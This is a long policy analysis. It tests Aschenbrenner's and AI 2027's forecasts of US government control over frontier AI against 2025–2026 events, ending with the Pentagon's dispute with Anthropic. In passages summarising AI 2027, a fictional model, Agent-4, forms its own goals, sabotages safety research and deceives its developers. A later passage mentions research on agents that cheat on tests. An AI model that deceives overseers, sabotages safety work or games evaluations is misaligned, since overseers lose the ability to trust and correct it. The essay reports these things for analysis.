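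The Manhattan Project fits his forecast better in one respect, since the government ended up running it. But in 1941 there was no private atomic bomb industry to merge. With AI, the government would have to take over from companies that already had the staff, chips and customers, and could hire lobbyists and lawyers.

Aschenbrenner calls the government project inevitable but its timing uncertain, and he allows that officials may not realise an intelligence explosion is happening until they are in the middle of it. His forecast therefore has two versions, one that the project will exist by the end of 2028 and another that the government will step in whenever a lab comes close to superintelligence. Slow AI progress could make the first version wrong without testing the second.

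### The government's part in *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, published in August 2021, stopped at 2026 because, as he later admitted, he "chickened out" of going further. In their notes to *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland credit it with foreseeing sweeping export controls on AI chips, which the Commerce Department first imposed in October 2022. Kokotajlo is partly assessing his own work here, but the scenario preceded this major federal intervention by more than a year.

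*AI 2027* follows the government throughout its scenario. It measures AI's abilities partly with a multiplier for how much they speed up research on better algorithms. A multiplier of 3 means that the leading company, OpenBrain, makes as much of this progress in one week with AI as it would in three weeks without it. Readers can use the multiplier to match nearly everything the government does to a level of AI capability.

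#### Reassurance and a defence contract, late 2025 to late 2026

At the start of AI 2027, the government hears about risks from the AI company itself. In late 2025, OpenBrain finishes training Agent-1, a model that is good at hacking and could substantially help terrorists design biological weapons. OpenBrain tells the government that it has trained Agent-1 to refuse malicious requests. No official in the story checks whether this is true.

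American officials then play almost no part for about a year, although the multiplier has reached 1.5 by early 2026. The Chinese government acts first, in mid-2026, when its leader begins to nationalise the country's AI research and gather its best researchers around one company, the fictional DeepCent.

In AI 2027, the US Defense Department starts buying directly from OpenBrain in late 2026, for cyber operations, data analysis and research. Procurement rules and bureaucracy slow its use of the models. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain in their notes that the contract is public but that OpenBrain's communications don't emphasise it.

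The same note describes the contract as a DX-rated "other transaction" agreement, a flexible form that avoids most of the usual procurement rules. DX is the highest priority rating for defence orders, and its legal force comes from Title I of the Defense Production Act. The scenario therefore first uses the act in 2026 to give one customer priority, well before anyone considers using it against OpenBrain's competitors. Kokotajlo and Lifland say they are not at all confident about this type of contract and chose it to be specific.

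#### Briefings and a theft, January to May 2027

By January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, which triples the speed of the company's algorithmic research, but it doesn't release the model. Only a small group knows Agent-2's full capabilities. Kokotajlo and Lifland count 200 people at OpenBrain and 50 in government: 15 at the White House, ten each at the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, and five at the AI Safety Institute. Several Chinese spies also know.

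Nobody from Congress is on the list. Kokotajlo and Lifland consider Congress and the courts too slow, too badly informed, and too divided or deferential to the president to stop OpenBrain. The company therefore concentrates on the White House, the only institution that could stop it. A friendly president can also cut red tape, help with security, override state laws and perhaps slow down competitors.

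The February briefing to the National Security Council, the Defense Department and the AI Safety Institute moves AI from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities, behind whatever crisis is dominating the news. But the president only adds security requirements to the defence contract, because advisers from the technology industry warn him that nationalising OpenBrain would kill "the goose that lays the golden eggs".

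Chinese spies then steal Agent-2, using an insider's credentials to copy its weights in pieces from 25 servers in less than two hours. The White House responds by putting military and intelligence staff on OpenBrain's security team, and the president authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little immediate damage. The theft is the story's main trigger for closer government control, and Aschenbrenner had expected espionage to play much the same role.

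In the shorter summary on AI 2027's website, OpenBrain signs a contract with the government after the theft, partly to keep the president's favor, whereas in the full text the government tightens a contract that already exists. The full text is better to check against events because its late-2026 contract is a separate prediction.

By May the president and his advisers have seen an early version of Agent-3, which can do any coding task at least as well as the best human engineers, and much faster. They agree that AGI is probably imminent but disagree about what it means for the country. Under the defence contract, everyone working on OpenBrain's models now has two months to get a security clearance. Some foreigners, employees with suspect political views and people sympathetic to AI safety lose their jobs or their access, the last group because officials fear they might leak. One spy remains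 at the company. Britain's AI Safety Institute knows nothing about the new systems, because OpenBrain promised to share models with it only before releasing them to outsiders.

#### Contingency plans and a joint committee, July to October 2027

In July OpenBrain's rivals ask for regulation that would slow OpenBrain down, but they fail because the president is on its side. Outside evaluators then get one week with Agent-3-mini, a cheaper version of OpenBrain's best model, before its release. They find that someone with access to the weights could retrain it to give amateurs detailed instructions for making a biological weapon. The government thinks terrorists with a stolen copy would have a significant chance of destroying civilisation. OpenBrain releases the model anyway, relying on its safeguards and on keeping the weights on its own servers, and no federal agency blocks the release.

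The White House becomes seriously alarmed only in August, when the multiplier is 25. It tightens chip export controls, orders OpenBrain to cut more of its internet connections and wiretaps its employees, which finally exposes the last spy. Other measures are still only plans or ideas:

- If America's lead were in danger, the government could use the Defense Production Act to give competitors' data centres to OpenBrain.
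- As a last resort to protect that lead, the Pentagon could attack Chinese data centres.
- In case an AI goes rogue, a smaller group of officials agrees with OpenBrain on an emergency shutdown system for data centres.
- Separately, diplomats consider what an arms control treaty with China might look like, although officials generally prefer to extend America's lead.

Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that the data centre plan would be "a huge political and legal nightmare" if the competing companies' chief executives resisted, though the government might be able to buy their consent.

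In September OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better than any human at AI research and has developed goals of its own. Safety researchers find evidence that it is sabotaging their work. The story reaches the press in October and causes a public outcry, and the government amends the defence contract again to create a joint oversight committee of company leaders and officials. The committee must decide whether to keep using Agent-4 or go back to a less capable model. According to AI 2027's summary, the committee's members would lose much of their own power by slowing down.

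The story has two endings. If the committee continues the race, the government deploys OpenBrain's systems throughout the military and among policymakers, and the AI eventually kills everyone. If the committee slows down, the government carries out the August plan, using the Defense Production Act to combine the leading American AI projects and give OpenBrain more computing power, and brings in outside researchers to help make the new systems safe. The committee then has a superintelligence that obeys it, and the public depends on the goodwill of a few executives and officials.

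Until the endings of AI 2027, the government gets nearly everything it obtains from OpenBrain through one contract, including the security requirements, the clearances and finally the seats on the committee. Congress passes no law on frontier models, and no agency licenses them. This arrangement is plausible for a company that wants the government's protection. But AI 2027 would be a poor guide to a dispute with a company that refused the government's terms, because OpenBrain and the White House want mostly the same things.

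### How literally to take *AI 2027*

Eli Lifland, one of *AI 2027*'s lead authors, told Daniel Filan in the August 2026 AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that for the big questions, including government involvement, "we tried to basically say what we thought was most likely". He and his co-authors also had to choose specific details to tell a story, and they considered many of those individual choices unlikely.

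The broad course of events therefore deserves a stricter test than the details. Lifland would stand behind the assumption that the government learns early, hesitates, and gets closer to the leading company as AI improves. He would presumably be less committed to details such as a committee in October 2027 or a list of 50 officials.

He also described a problem with writing down the most likely event at every step. If a particular kind of shock has a 3% chance of happening each month, the most likely story for any single month leaves it out. But the chance of at least one such shock in two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%, so a story that always chose the most likely next month would contain too few shocks. The team tried to correct for this, but Lifland thinks it probably didn't go far enough. This is a reason to expect more sudden events in the government storyline than *AI 2027* contains,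 though it doesn't help predict which ones.

AI 2027 has a superhuman coder appear in March 2027, but the team's median estimates for that milestone ranged from 2028 to 2030. According to Lifland, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was around 2027 when they began writing and had moved somewhat later by the time they published. The whole team still regarded 2027 as one of the most likely single years, which is compatible with believing that AGI will probably come later. A one-year delay in both the technology and the government's response would not have surprised them.

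Lifland wrote the first draft in early 2024, with some help from Kokotajlo, when Biden was still president and the AI Safety Institute was new. That timing may help explain why an institute of that name still receives briefings in the scenario's 2027. But much of the draft changed before publication, so the timing doesn't prove that the government storyline is a product of the Biden years.

Kokotajlo and Lifland also write that some people mix forecasts with recommendations in the hope of making the forecasts come true, but "we emphatically are not doing this". Aschenbrenner could not make the same denial, because he wants The Project to happen early.

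### A forecasting workshop puts numbers on it

Neither scenario gives a probability for its government storyline. A forecasting workshop supplied one in May 2025, with organisers from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a Washington think tank. Its report, *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, describes a three-hour online meeting of six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy. The experts had worked in places such as the Defense Department, the CIA and the government divisions of AI companies.

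The organisers first defined the system in question, which they called AIR-10, as one that makes leading teams' research on algorithms and model designs ten times faster. In principle, one could test a candidate by having judges blindly compare the work of teams given ten weeks without any AI released after 2022 with that of teams given one week with the new system. They note that Aschenbrenner defines AGI in nearly the same way, as a system that can fit a decade of algorithmic progress into less than a year.

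A project counted as government-led only if federal officials both decided when to start and stop developing the system and acquired the finished model to use as they wished. Strong regulation did not count. A project also did not count if the president received daily reports on a training run and could halt it, but the company kept the finished model to itself.

The participants then estimated the probability that a government-led project would build the first AIR-10, assuming that someone in the United States built it by the end of 2035. Their average estimate was 34%, with forecasters averaging 28% and policy experts 40%. Participants also gave a range for what an ideally informed forecaster might answer, which averaged 11% to 61%.

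They divided the 34% among five types of project:

| Type of government-led project | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Government coordinates several labs | 14% |
| One private lab works under a voluntary contract | 9% |
| A government lab does all the work | 4% |
| Government nationalises a private lab's project partway through | 4% |
| Government legally compels a private lab | 3% |

The most likely type is close to Aschenbrenner's merger of the labs. Nationalisation and compulsion together get only 7%, because participants thought officials would prefer less coercive methods that let them draw on private talent. The workshop defined compulsion as forcing a company to accept a contract. A contract signed willingly counts as voluntary even if the government later uses the Defense Production Act to prioritise the work, so OpenBrain's DX-rated agreement would be voluntary.

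Participants estimated a 46% chance that, if a government-led project built AIR-10, the military or the intelligence agencies would control it. Both scenarios give defence officials a larger role than that estimate suggests.

#### Where the two scenarios fall

The scenarios differ in how much control the government has when AI can first compress a decade of research into a year, the threshold in the workshop's definition. In Aschenbrenner's forecast, The Project is under way before then, so officials control the first AIR-10. In *AI 2027*, the multiplier reaches 10 in June 2027, when the government has a contract with OpenBrain and staff on its security team but no authority over training. The joint committee comes four months later. *AI 2027* would therefore probably count as a private project, the outcome to which the workshop gave a 66% probability.

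The participants' reasons help explain why the two could differ. They gave fear of China and the government's record of leading ambitious technical projects as reasons to expect a government-led project. Their reasons for doubt were that AI may advance too quickly for Washington to organise one and that large appropriations are hard to get. Officials also might not notice a tenfold research speed-up in time, because it has no obvious public moment like a nuclear explosion. *AI 2027* follows this last possibility fairly closely, since the White House becomes alarmed two months after the tenfold speed-up.

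#### How much weight the 34% can bear

Eleven people is a small group, though the organisers cite research suggesting that larger groups are only slightly more accurate. They had invited 26, so those who accepted may differ from those who declined. The discussion barely changed anyone's estimate, which suggests that the disagreement came from basic views about government that three hours of conversation couldn't settle.

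The historical record was also mixed. The organisers sorted 35 American innovations into five groups and calculated how often the government had led the project. The share was 78% for very expensive projects, 63% for ambitious scientific and engineering projects, 57% for technologies with both beneficial and harmful uses, 40% for general-purpose technologies, and 23% for earlier AI developments. A simple model that treated all five groups as equally relevant produced 59%. Participants' estimates were well below that and closer to the record for AI itself, which private companies have mostly built.

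The forecasting website Metaculus gave an even lower estimate at the time, a 13% chance that a government project would develop "transformative AI". The two questions use different definitions, which may explain part of the gap. Neither figure supports Aschenbrenner's description of the project as inevitable. The workshop's estimate also covers the period to 2035, seven years more than he allowed.

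### Six assumptions to check

The table lists the claims about government that are specific enough to compare with events. The last column includes *AI 2027*'s research multiplier where it gives one, so readers can check the claim by capability as well as by date.

| Assumption | Scenario | Date | AI capability at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington's mood turns sombre, and officials discuss a Manhattan Project for AGI | *Situational Awareness* | Around 2026 or 2027 | AI already beats PhDs at raw problem-solving; a frightening demonstration may have occurred |
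| A government-led AGI project is under way, with merged labs and a secure site | *Situational Awareness* | Late 2026 to 2028 | Agents are starting to automate software engineering widely; the intelligence explosion has not begun |
| The Defense Department contracts directly with the leading developer for cyber work, data analysis and research | *AI 2027* | Late 2026 | Multiplier between 1.5 and about 2 |
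| The developer briefs security officials on an unreleased model, and the president puts off major action | *AI 2027* | February 2027 | Slightly worse than the best human hackers, but in thousands of copies; multiplier of 3 |
| Officials plan to use the Defense Production Act to move computing power to the leading developer | *AI 2027* | August 2027; they carry out the plan only in the slowdown ending | AI dominates AI research; multiplier of 25 |
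| Officials gain a formal say over the leading developer's most capable model, through a joint committee | *AI 2027* | October 2027 | Better than any human at AI research, with evidence that the model is deceiving its developer; multiplier of about 50 |

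## Revocation and the AI Action Plan, January to December 2025

When *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025, President Trump had been in office for ten weeks and had already ended the federal reporting requirement for frontier developers. Both scenarios assume that the federal government mostly leaves those developers alone in this period. Officials openly declined to regulate them in 2025, but also bought their products, offered federal land for data centres and fought states that wanted their own rules.

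### What ended and what survived

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January, ending its instruction that the Commerce Department collect reports on large training runs and computing clusters. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, found that the government now relied largely on information and early access that companies volunteered. The government also temporarily lost the option of repeating the 2024 survey, because Congress let the main powers of the Defense Production Act lapse from 30 September 2025 until November.

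The notes to the US Code in Counsel Stack's *FEDERAL · 15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* attribute the revocation of Biden's order to the order of 20 January. Many accounts attribute it to Executive Order 14179 of 23 January. Trump did so himself in December, in the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), where he called Biden's order an "attempt to paralyze this industry".

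The later order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), gave officials three tasks. Agencies had to suspend, revise or rescind whatever the review of Biden's AI policy found to be an obstacle to American "AI dominance". The White House budget office had 60 days to revise two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI. White House advisers had 180 days to write an action plan.

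The budget office issued its new memoranda on 3 April, ten days late. Agencies still had to appoint chief AI officers, publish inventories of their AI systems and test high-impact systems before using them. The administration kept rules for the government's own AI but dropped the reporting duty for developers.

Other parts of Biden's policy outlasted his presidency, including the national security memorandum and the AI Safety Institute. His order of 14 January 2025 on data centres and power for AI lasted until 23 July, when Trump replaced it with his own.

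### The AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI

In February 2025 Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that overly restrictive rules would paralyse one of the most promising technologies in generations. In June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Although the institute had never had the power to limit anyone, he said in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards."

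CAISI kept most of its predecessor's work. It remained the industry's main contact in government for testing, and would still sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of national security risks. Lutnick's department told it to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Biden's memorandum had also listed the risk of models acting autonomously, which matters most in *AI 2027*. CAISI could still study that risk, since the department had named its three only as examples, but nobody was asking it to.

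CAISI would also put new emphasis on examining Chinese models for backdoors and foreign influence, and on representing the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology.

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie published a statement from the advocacy group ARI welcoming "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". In *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics*, Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competitiveness.

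CAISI's later work supports ARI's reading of the testing and Carvao's reading of the public message. In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic both described continuing confidential work with CAISI and its British counterpart, which had found weaknesses in the companies' defences against jailbreaks. The same month CAISI published a comparison of American models with those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. It found DeepSeek's models more expensive, easier to attack and inclined to repeat Communist Party narratives.

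By March 2026 CAISI had also published research on AI agents that cheat on tests to raise their scores, according to a presentation by its parent agency, NIST (2026). This research is closer to the concerns raised in *AI 2027* than anything in Lutnick's statement.

#### Who let the government in

In that presentation, NIST counted three agreements with frontier labs. The agreements gave CAISI access to models before and after release, and waived the terms of service that would forbid its staff from jailbreaking them. Egan and colleagues report that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had signed agreements. They note that xAI's published documentation for Grok 4 and Google's for Gemini 2.5 did not explicitly mention sharing information with the government. Lawyers reportedly advised at least one developer not to help the government assess chemical, biological or nuclear risks, because doing so might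 expose it to lawsuits or regulation.

CAISI also had little money. It received between $10 million and $20 million in fiscal year 2025, out of just under $1.1 billion for all of NIST, and the budget proposals for 2026 did not increase its share. Egan and colleagues estimated that CAISI needed $59.2 million a year. Britain planned to give its institute $88 million for 2026. In its 2025 budget request, NIST offered at most $164,000 a year for a job in AI evaluation, while OpenAI advertised similar work for $200,000 to $370,000 plus shares.

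In *AI 2027*, five people at the AI Safety Institute know the full capabilities of the leading company's secret model. The real institute could see a model early if its developer agreed, but a developer that wanted to hide something had no duty to contact the institute.

### The AI Action Plan

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025, a day after the 180-day deadline. Egan and colleagues point out that the length of software task AI models could complete nearly tripled during those 180 days.

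CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* names the plan's three authors: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser; David Sacks, his special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and acting national security adviser. The plan is a list of "recommended policy actions" for agencies. The law firm McDermott Will & Schulte's client alert *White House releases “America’s AI Action Plan”* (2025) noted that the plan's goals are nonbinding. The text, available in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), attaches no sum of money to any of them.

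The Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) is the best public check on what followed. The think tank counted 103 recommendations and looked for public evidence on each as of 27 August 2026. It judged seven complete, 54 partly implemented and nine in progress, and could not verify anything about the other 33. Some of that work may be secret, so the 33 are not necessarily all failures. Agencies did best on recommendations they could satisfy by publishing a document.

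#### Deregulation, data centres and exports

Most of the plan was about removing obstacles to AI. In September 2025, the White House science office asked businesses and the public which federal rules were holding AI back. The plan had also told the Federal Trade Commission to reconsider past cases against AI companies. In December, the commission set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake customer reviews.

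On the day the plan came out, Trump signed an executive order to speed up permits for data centres and make federal land available for them. The Energy Department had identified 16 possible sites in April, while Biden's infrastructure order was still in force, and later selected four for a first round. The federal fast-track permitting programme took on its first data centre project, an expansion in Richmond. A year later the Wilson Center found no completed data centre, delivered power or measurable cut in permitting times that it could attribute to the plan. It blamed the general difficulty of building in America more than it blamed the administration.

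A second order that day created a programme to export American AI as complete packages, from chips and data centres to models and applications. The Commerce Department received 78 applications to the programme, but by 27 August 2026 it had not publicly named any package for priority support.

#### The safety items

In less noticed passages, however, the AI Action Plan says that the inner workings of frontier models "are poorly understood" and that the most powerful systems may soon pose new risks in hacking and in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It adds that the dangers in American models are probably a preview of what foreign adversaries will soon have. This reasoning gave a government that opposed regulation a reason to test American models.

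| Recommendation | Lead agency | Public result by late August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Test frontier models for national security risks | CAISI, with other expert agencies | Voluntary tests continue; several published evaluations |
| Fund research on interpretability, control and robustness | DARPA (the Pentagon's research agency), with CAISI and the National Science Foundation | The Wilson Center reports no programme |
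| Set up a centre for sharing AI security threats | Homeland Security Department | The Wilson Center reports no centre |
| Write standards for high-security AI data centres | Defense Department, intelligence agencies, NSC and NIST | NIST issued an initial draft |
| Screen orders for synthetic DNA, with enforcement | None named | The 2024 framework still applies; no new enforcement |

Evaluation went furthest, because CAISI already existed and had a budget, however small. It chairs the TRAINS task force, which includes the NSA, the Energy, Defense and Homeland Security departments, and the National Institutes of Health. These agencies supply the weapons and hacking expertise that a standards body lacks. CAISI also drafted guidance on running automated evaluations. The Wilson Center lists published evaluations of the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. The Kimi K3 evaluation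 was a preliminary assessment conducted jointly with Britain. The public record doesn't show whether other agencies act on the results.

Interpretability researchers try to work out why a model produces a given answer, and control researchers look for ways to keep a model from doing harm even if it tries to. Both fields are directly relevant to *AI 2027*, where researchers struggle to prove that Agent-4 is deceiving them. Joe O'Brien, a researcher at IAPS, the think tank involved in the May 2025 forecasting workshop, called the proposed DARPA programme "great to see" and asked for it to cover problems that industry neglects, such as interactions between several AI systems. More than a year later the proposal had no visible result, although DARPA funds related work under other programmes.

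On incident response, the plan proposed the threat-sharing centre and called for adding AI to the government's standard instructions for handling cyberattacks. But a 2015 law that protected companies when they shared cybersecurity information lapsed on 30 September 2025, ten weeks after the plan came out, and Congress had not renewed it by 1 November. The national plan for major cyber incidents dated from 2016, and officials had not finished updating it. Egan and colleagues also saw a larger gap in the AI plan, which would help agencies share what they learned but contained no procedure for changing policy quickly if a model turned out to be dangerous.

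In March 2026, NIST was still planning a workshop on data centre security and a study of gaps in existing standards. By August it had issued a draft that described threats and gaps and made basic recommendations. In *AI 2027*, Chinese spies copy a model's weights in February 2027, and on NIST's schedule a finished federal standard would have been hard to adopt before then.

Biosecurity has the weakest record. Laboratories order custom DNA from commercial suppliers, and screening those orders can stop someone from buying the parts of a dangerous virus. A 2024 framework already required federally funded researchers to use suppliers that attest to screening. In May 2025, Trump ordered a revision with real enforcement, due within 90 days, and his advisers repeated the request in July. As of August 2026, the Wilson Center had found neither a replacement nor the promised system for suppliers to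 warn one another about suspicious customers.

The Action Plan's defence chapter recommended agreements with cloud companies that would give the Pentagon priority access to computing power in a national emergency. This is close to a plot point in *AI 2027*, in which officials plan to help the developer OpenBrain, but the real proposal would have served the armed forces, by contract, and favoured no developer.

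### The Pentagon's contracts with four companies

In June 2025 the Defense Department signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with OpenAI to develop prototypes for combat and administrative work. On 14 July it announced agreements with Anthropic, Google and xAI, each also worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon's digital and AI office wanted the companies to build AI agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own, for a range of military tasks.

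*AI 2027* puts the Defense Department's first direct contract with OpenBrain in late 2026, more than a year after the real agreements. The real agreements also came at an earlier stage of AI capability. In the scenario, AI is already making OpenBrain's algorithmic research at least 50% faster when the Pentagon signs, an effect nobody had demonstrated by mid-2025.

AI 2027 was more accurate on a detail it presented as uncertain, since OpenAI's agreement was an "other transaction", like OpenBrain's in the scenario. However, the Pentagon announced no DX priority rating, and it bought from four rival companies at once. Unlike the Pentagon in the scenario, it therefore had alternatives if one company refused its terms.

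The contracts were small for the companies. The government may spend at most $800 million across the four. Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft expected to invest up to $320 billion in AI in 2025, 400 times as much. A developer could lose its contract without running short of money.

### The Genesis Mission

On 24 November 2025 Trump signed an order launching the Genesis Mission, which he called comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. The order directed the Energy Department to link its supercomputers, scientific data and laboratories into one platform, train AI models for science on it, and build AI agents that test hypotheses and run experiments. It gave the department 60 days to propose at least 20 scientific challenges and 270 days to show the platform working on one of them.

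Aschenbrenner predicted a government project to build AGI, with merged labs and officials in charge of the most advanced systems. Genesis has also been compared to the Manhattan Project, and it came a year before his earliest date, but it applies AI to physics, energy, biology and materials. It gives officials no say over what OpenAI or Anthropic trains, and those companies joined as partners under agreements the department announced in December.

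The Genesis order provided no new money and relied on funds Congress had already appropriated. In December, the Department of Energy announced more than $320 million in related investments, whereas Aschenbrenner expects trillions. Genesis is therefore an example of the government promoting AI. As evidence for The Project, it shows at most that the comparison with the Manhattan Project had become respectable in Washington.

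### The fight over state laws

The federal government could not keep AI developers free of regulation on its own, because states were writing their own AI laws in 2025. In May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of these laws for ten years. Senate Republicans turned the moratorium into a condition on federal funds. A last-minute compromise to shorten it to five years collapsed, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

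The margin exaggerates the agreement, because even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's leading supporter in the Senate, voted to strike it once the compromise had failed. Still, the president's party had declined to give AI companies the protection they wanted. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that Congress is too slow, divided or deferential to stop OpenBrain. Here, divisions in Congress blocked a favour to the industry, a possibility their story leaves out.

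In *White House unveils AI Action Plan*, Andrews described the July plan as another attempt to stop states from regulating AI. Under the plan, agencies should consider a state's AI laws when awarding money, but Washington should not interfere with "prudent laws". In September, California passed a law that its supporters would call prudent. It required the largest developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents, and it used the same general threshold as Biden's order, 10²⁶ operations.

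On 11 December Trump took a harder line on state AI laws in Executive Order 14365. He told the attorney general to form a task force within 30 days to sue states over these laws, and gave the Commerce Department 90 days to list the ones it found onerous. He also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override state rules except those on child safety, data centre infrastructure and state purchasing. The Justice Department created the task force in January 2026.

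### Vance and *AI 2027*

In May 2025 the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Vance on his podcast, where Kokotajlo had recently been a guest. Vance said he had read "the paper of the guy that you had on". Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI development if a system seemed to be getting out of control. Vance answered, "I don't know." He worried that China would not pause, and that Americans would end up "enslaved" to Chinese AI.

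The remark is good evidence that the argument of *AI 2027* had reached Vice President Vance within two months, and it shows that he understood the question well enough not to dismiss it. But an official cannot learn from a public scenario what the latest systems can do, and the remark does not indicate whether Vance had received private briefings from companies or intelligence agencies by then. Nor does it show what the president or the Defense Department believed.

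The reading did not visibly change policy either. Two months later the White House published a plan to win the AI race, with no provision for a pause. The plan's passages on poorly understood models and future weapons risks are better evidence of awareness than the interview, because three senior officials signed them and assigned agencies to follow up. But the follow-up depended on companies giving those agencies access.

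### Was the government passive?

The scenarios arguably got 2025 right, because no federal agency could require a frontier developer to report a training run, test a model or delay a release. The Action Plan said the choice to release model weights was "fundamentally up to the developer". Officials kept testing voluntary, and the president tried to remove mandatory state rules. The government did little to OpenBrain's real counterparts in 2025, as a reader of *AI 2027* would have expected.

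Aschenbrenner expected officials to stand aside because they did not yet understand what was coming. That explanation fits less well, because by July 2025 the White House had described several of the dangers in writing and still chose not to regulate. Its position is closer to that of the president in *AI 2027*, who hears the warnings but leaves the company alone because he fears damaging it. The difference will matter if capabilities keep rising, since new information may be less likely to change the policy of a government that has already decided not to regulate than of one that has not been paying attention.

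Still, the government was active. It bought AI from four companies, offered them federal land, promoted their exports and sued states on their behalf. In August 2025 it took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel, worth $8.9 billion, and paid with grants it already owed the company. In the scenarios, the government takes anything close to ownership only in a crisis. The administration also set one condition on model output. Under an order Trump signed in July, agencies could buy only language models that met his standard of ideological neutrality. A developer could ignore the standard if it gave up federal customers.

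The scenarios underplayed this industrial policy. *AI 2027* gives American officials almost nothing to do between late 2025 and late 2026, and Aschenbrenner places the major public effort after the mood in Washington changes. The omission did little to make their timing less accurate, because by August 2026 the promised sites and export packages had added no visible computing power. Private companies were paying for the build-out anyway.

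The passivity assumption holds for 2025 on the narrower question of who made the decisions inside the labs, because the developers made them. The government's main new source of influence over the developers was that summer's contracts, whose terms either side could refuse.

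## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and the threat of compulsion, early 2026

In early 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, refused the Pentagon's terms in a dispute over two restrictions in its usage policy. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to overrule the company, but instead shut it out of defence work. In the scenarios, by contrast, officials consider such measures only when AI is close to superhuman or a foreign rival is catching up.

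The most detailed account of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Lin ruled mostly for Anthropic, but she based nearly all of her chronology on undisputed facts.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic had received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Anthropic's policy for defence customers was looser than its public one. The defence policy allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see what officials asked the model to do.

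In autumn 2025 the department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, and told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth turned the demand into general policy, ordering officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that lawmakers had not written existing surveillance law with AI in mind, so the government could lawfully learn far more about Americans than anyone intended. On weapons, he argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for decisions in which a mistake could kill people. Better models could remove the weapons objection but would strengthen the one about surveillance. Amodei repeatedly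 offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Pentagon officials said they did not want to do either of the things Anthropic refused. According to WFMD, a Maryland radio station, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the department did not want autonomous weapons operating without human involvement. Officials objected instead to a supplier deciding which lawful uses the military could make of its product.

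Michael's best argument was his account of a December 2025 meeting. He said Anthropic's leaders told him there that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. No commander would want to depend on a phone call to a supplier during an operation. But Lin noted that this was an offer to relax the limits, and she found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in military decisions.

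### The ultimatum and the ban

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 pm on Friday 27 February to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk, which would limit the use of its products in defence contracts, or invoke the DPA to make it provide Claude without Anthropic's restrictions.

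The two threats contradict each other, because a supply-chain risk is a supplier the military must avoid, while a Defense Production Act order would have treated Claude as essential to the military.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 pm on the Friday, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. He also threatened to use the "Full Power of the Presidency", with civil and criminal consequences, if Anthropic was unhelpful during the phase-out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. By then, Lawfare reported, the administration had apparently dropped the DPA threat.

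Hegseth's ban on commercial activity was potentially the most damaging measure. Amazon and Google rent Anthropic much of its computing power, and both have military contracts. Taken literally, the ban would have forced them to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic, and losing their computing power could have stopped Anthropic from training new models. On Lawfare's podcast, law professor Alan Rozenshtein agreed that the ban resembled a secondary boycott, meaning pressure on a company's business partners. Hegseth's formal letter, dated 3 March, was much narrower. It barred Anthropic from supplying national security systems, directly or as a subcontractor.

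#### OpenAI takes a contract

Within hours of the ban, OpenAI announced a deal to supply AI to the Pentagon. Amodei had an obvious interest in criticizing the deal, and in a staff memo that later leaked he dismissed the "safety layer" OpenAI had reportedly agreed with the department as "safety theater". Elon Musk's xAI had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms for classified work, and other leading developers had accepted them for unclassified work.

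Because it had several suppliers, unlike the government in *AI 2027*, the Pentagon did not need to take over any of them.

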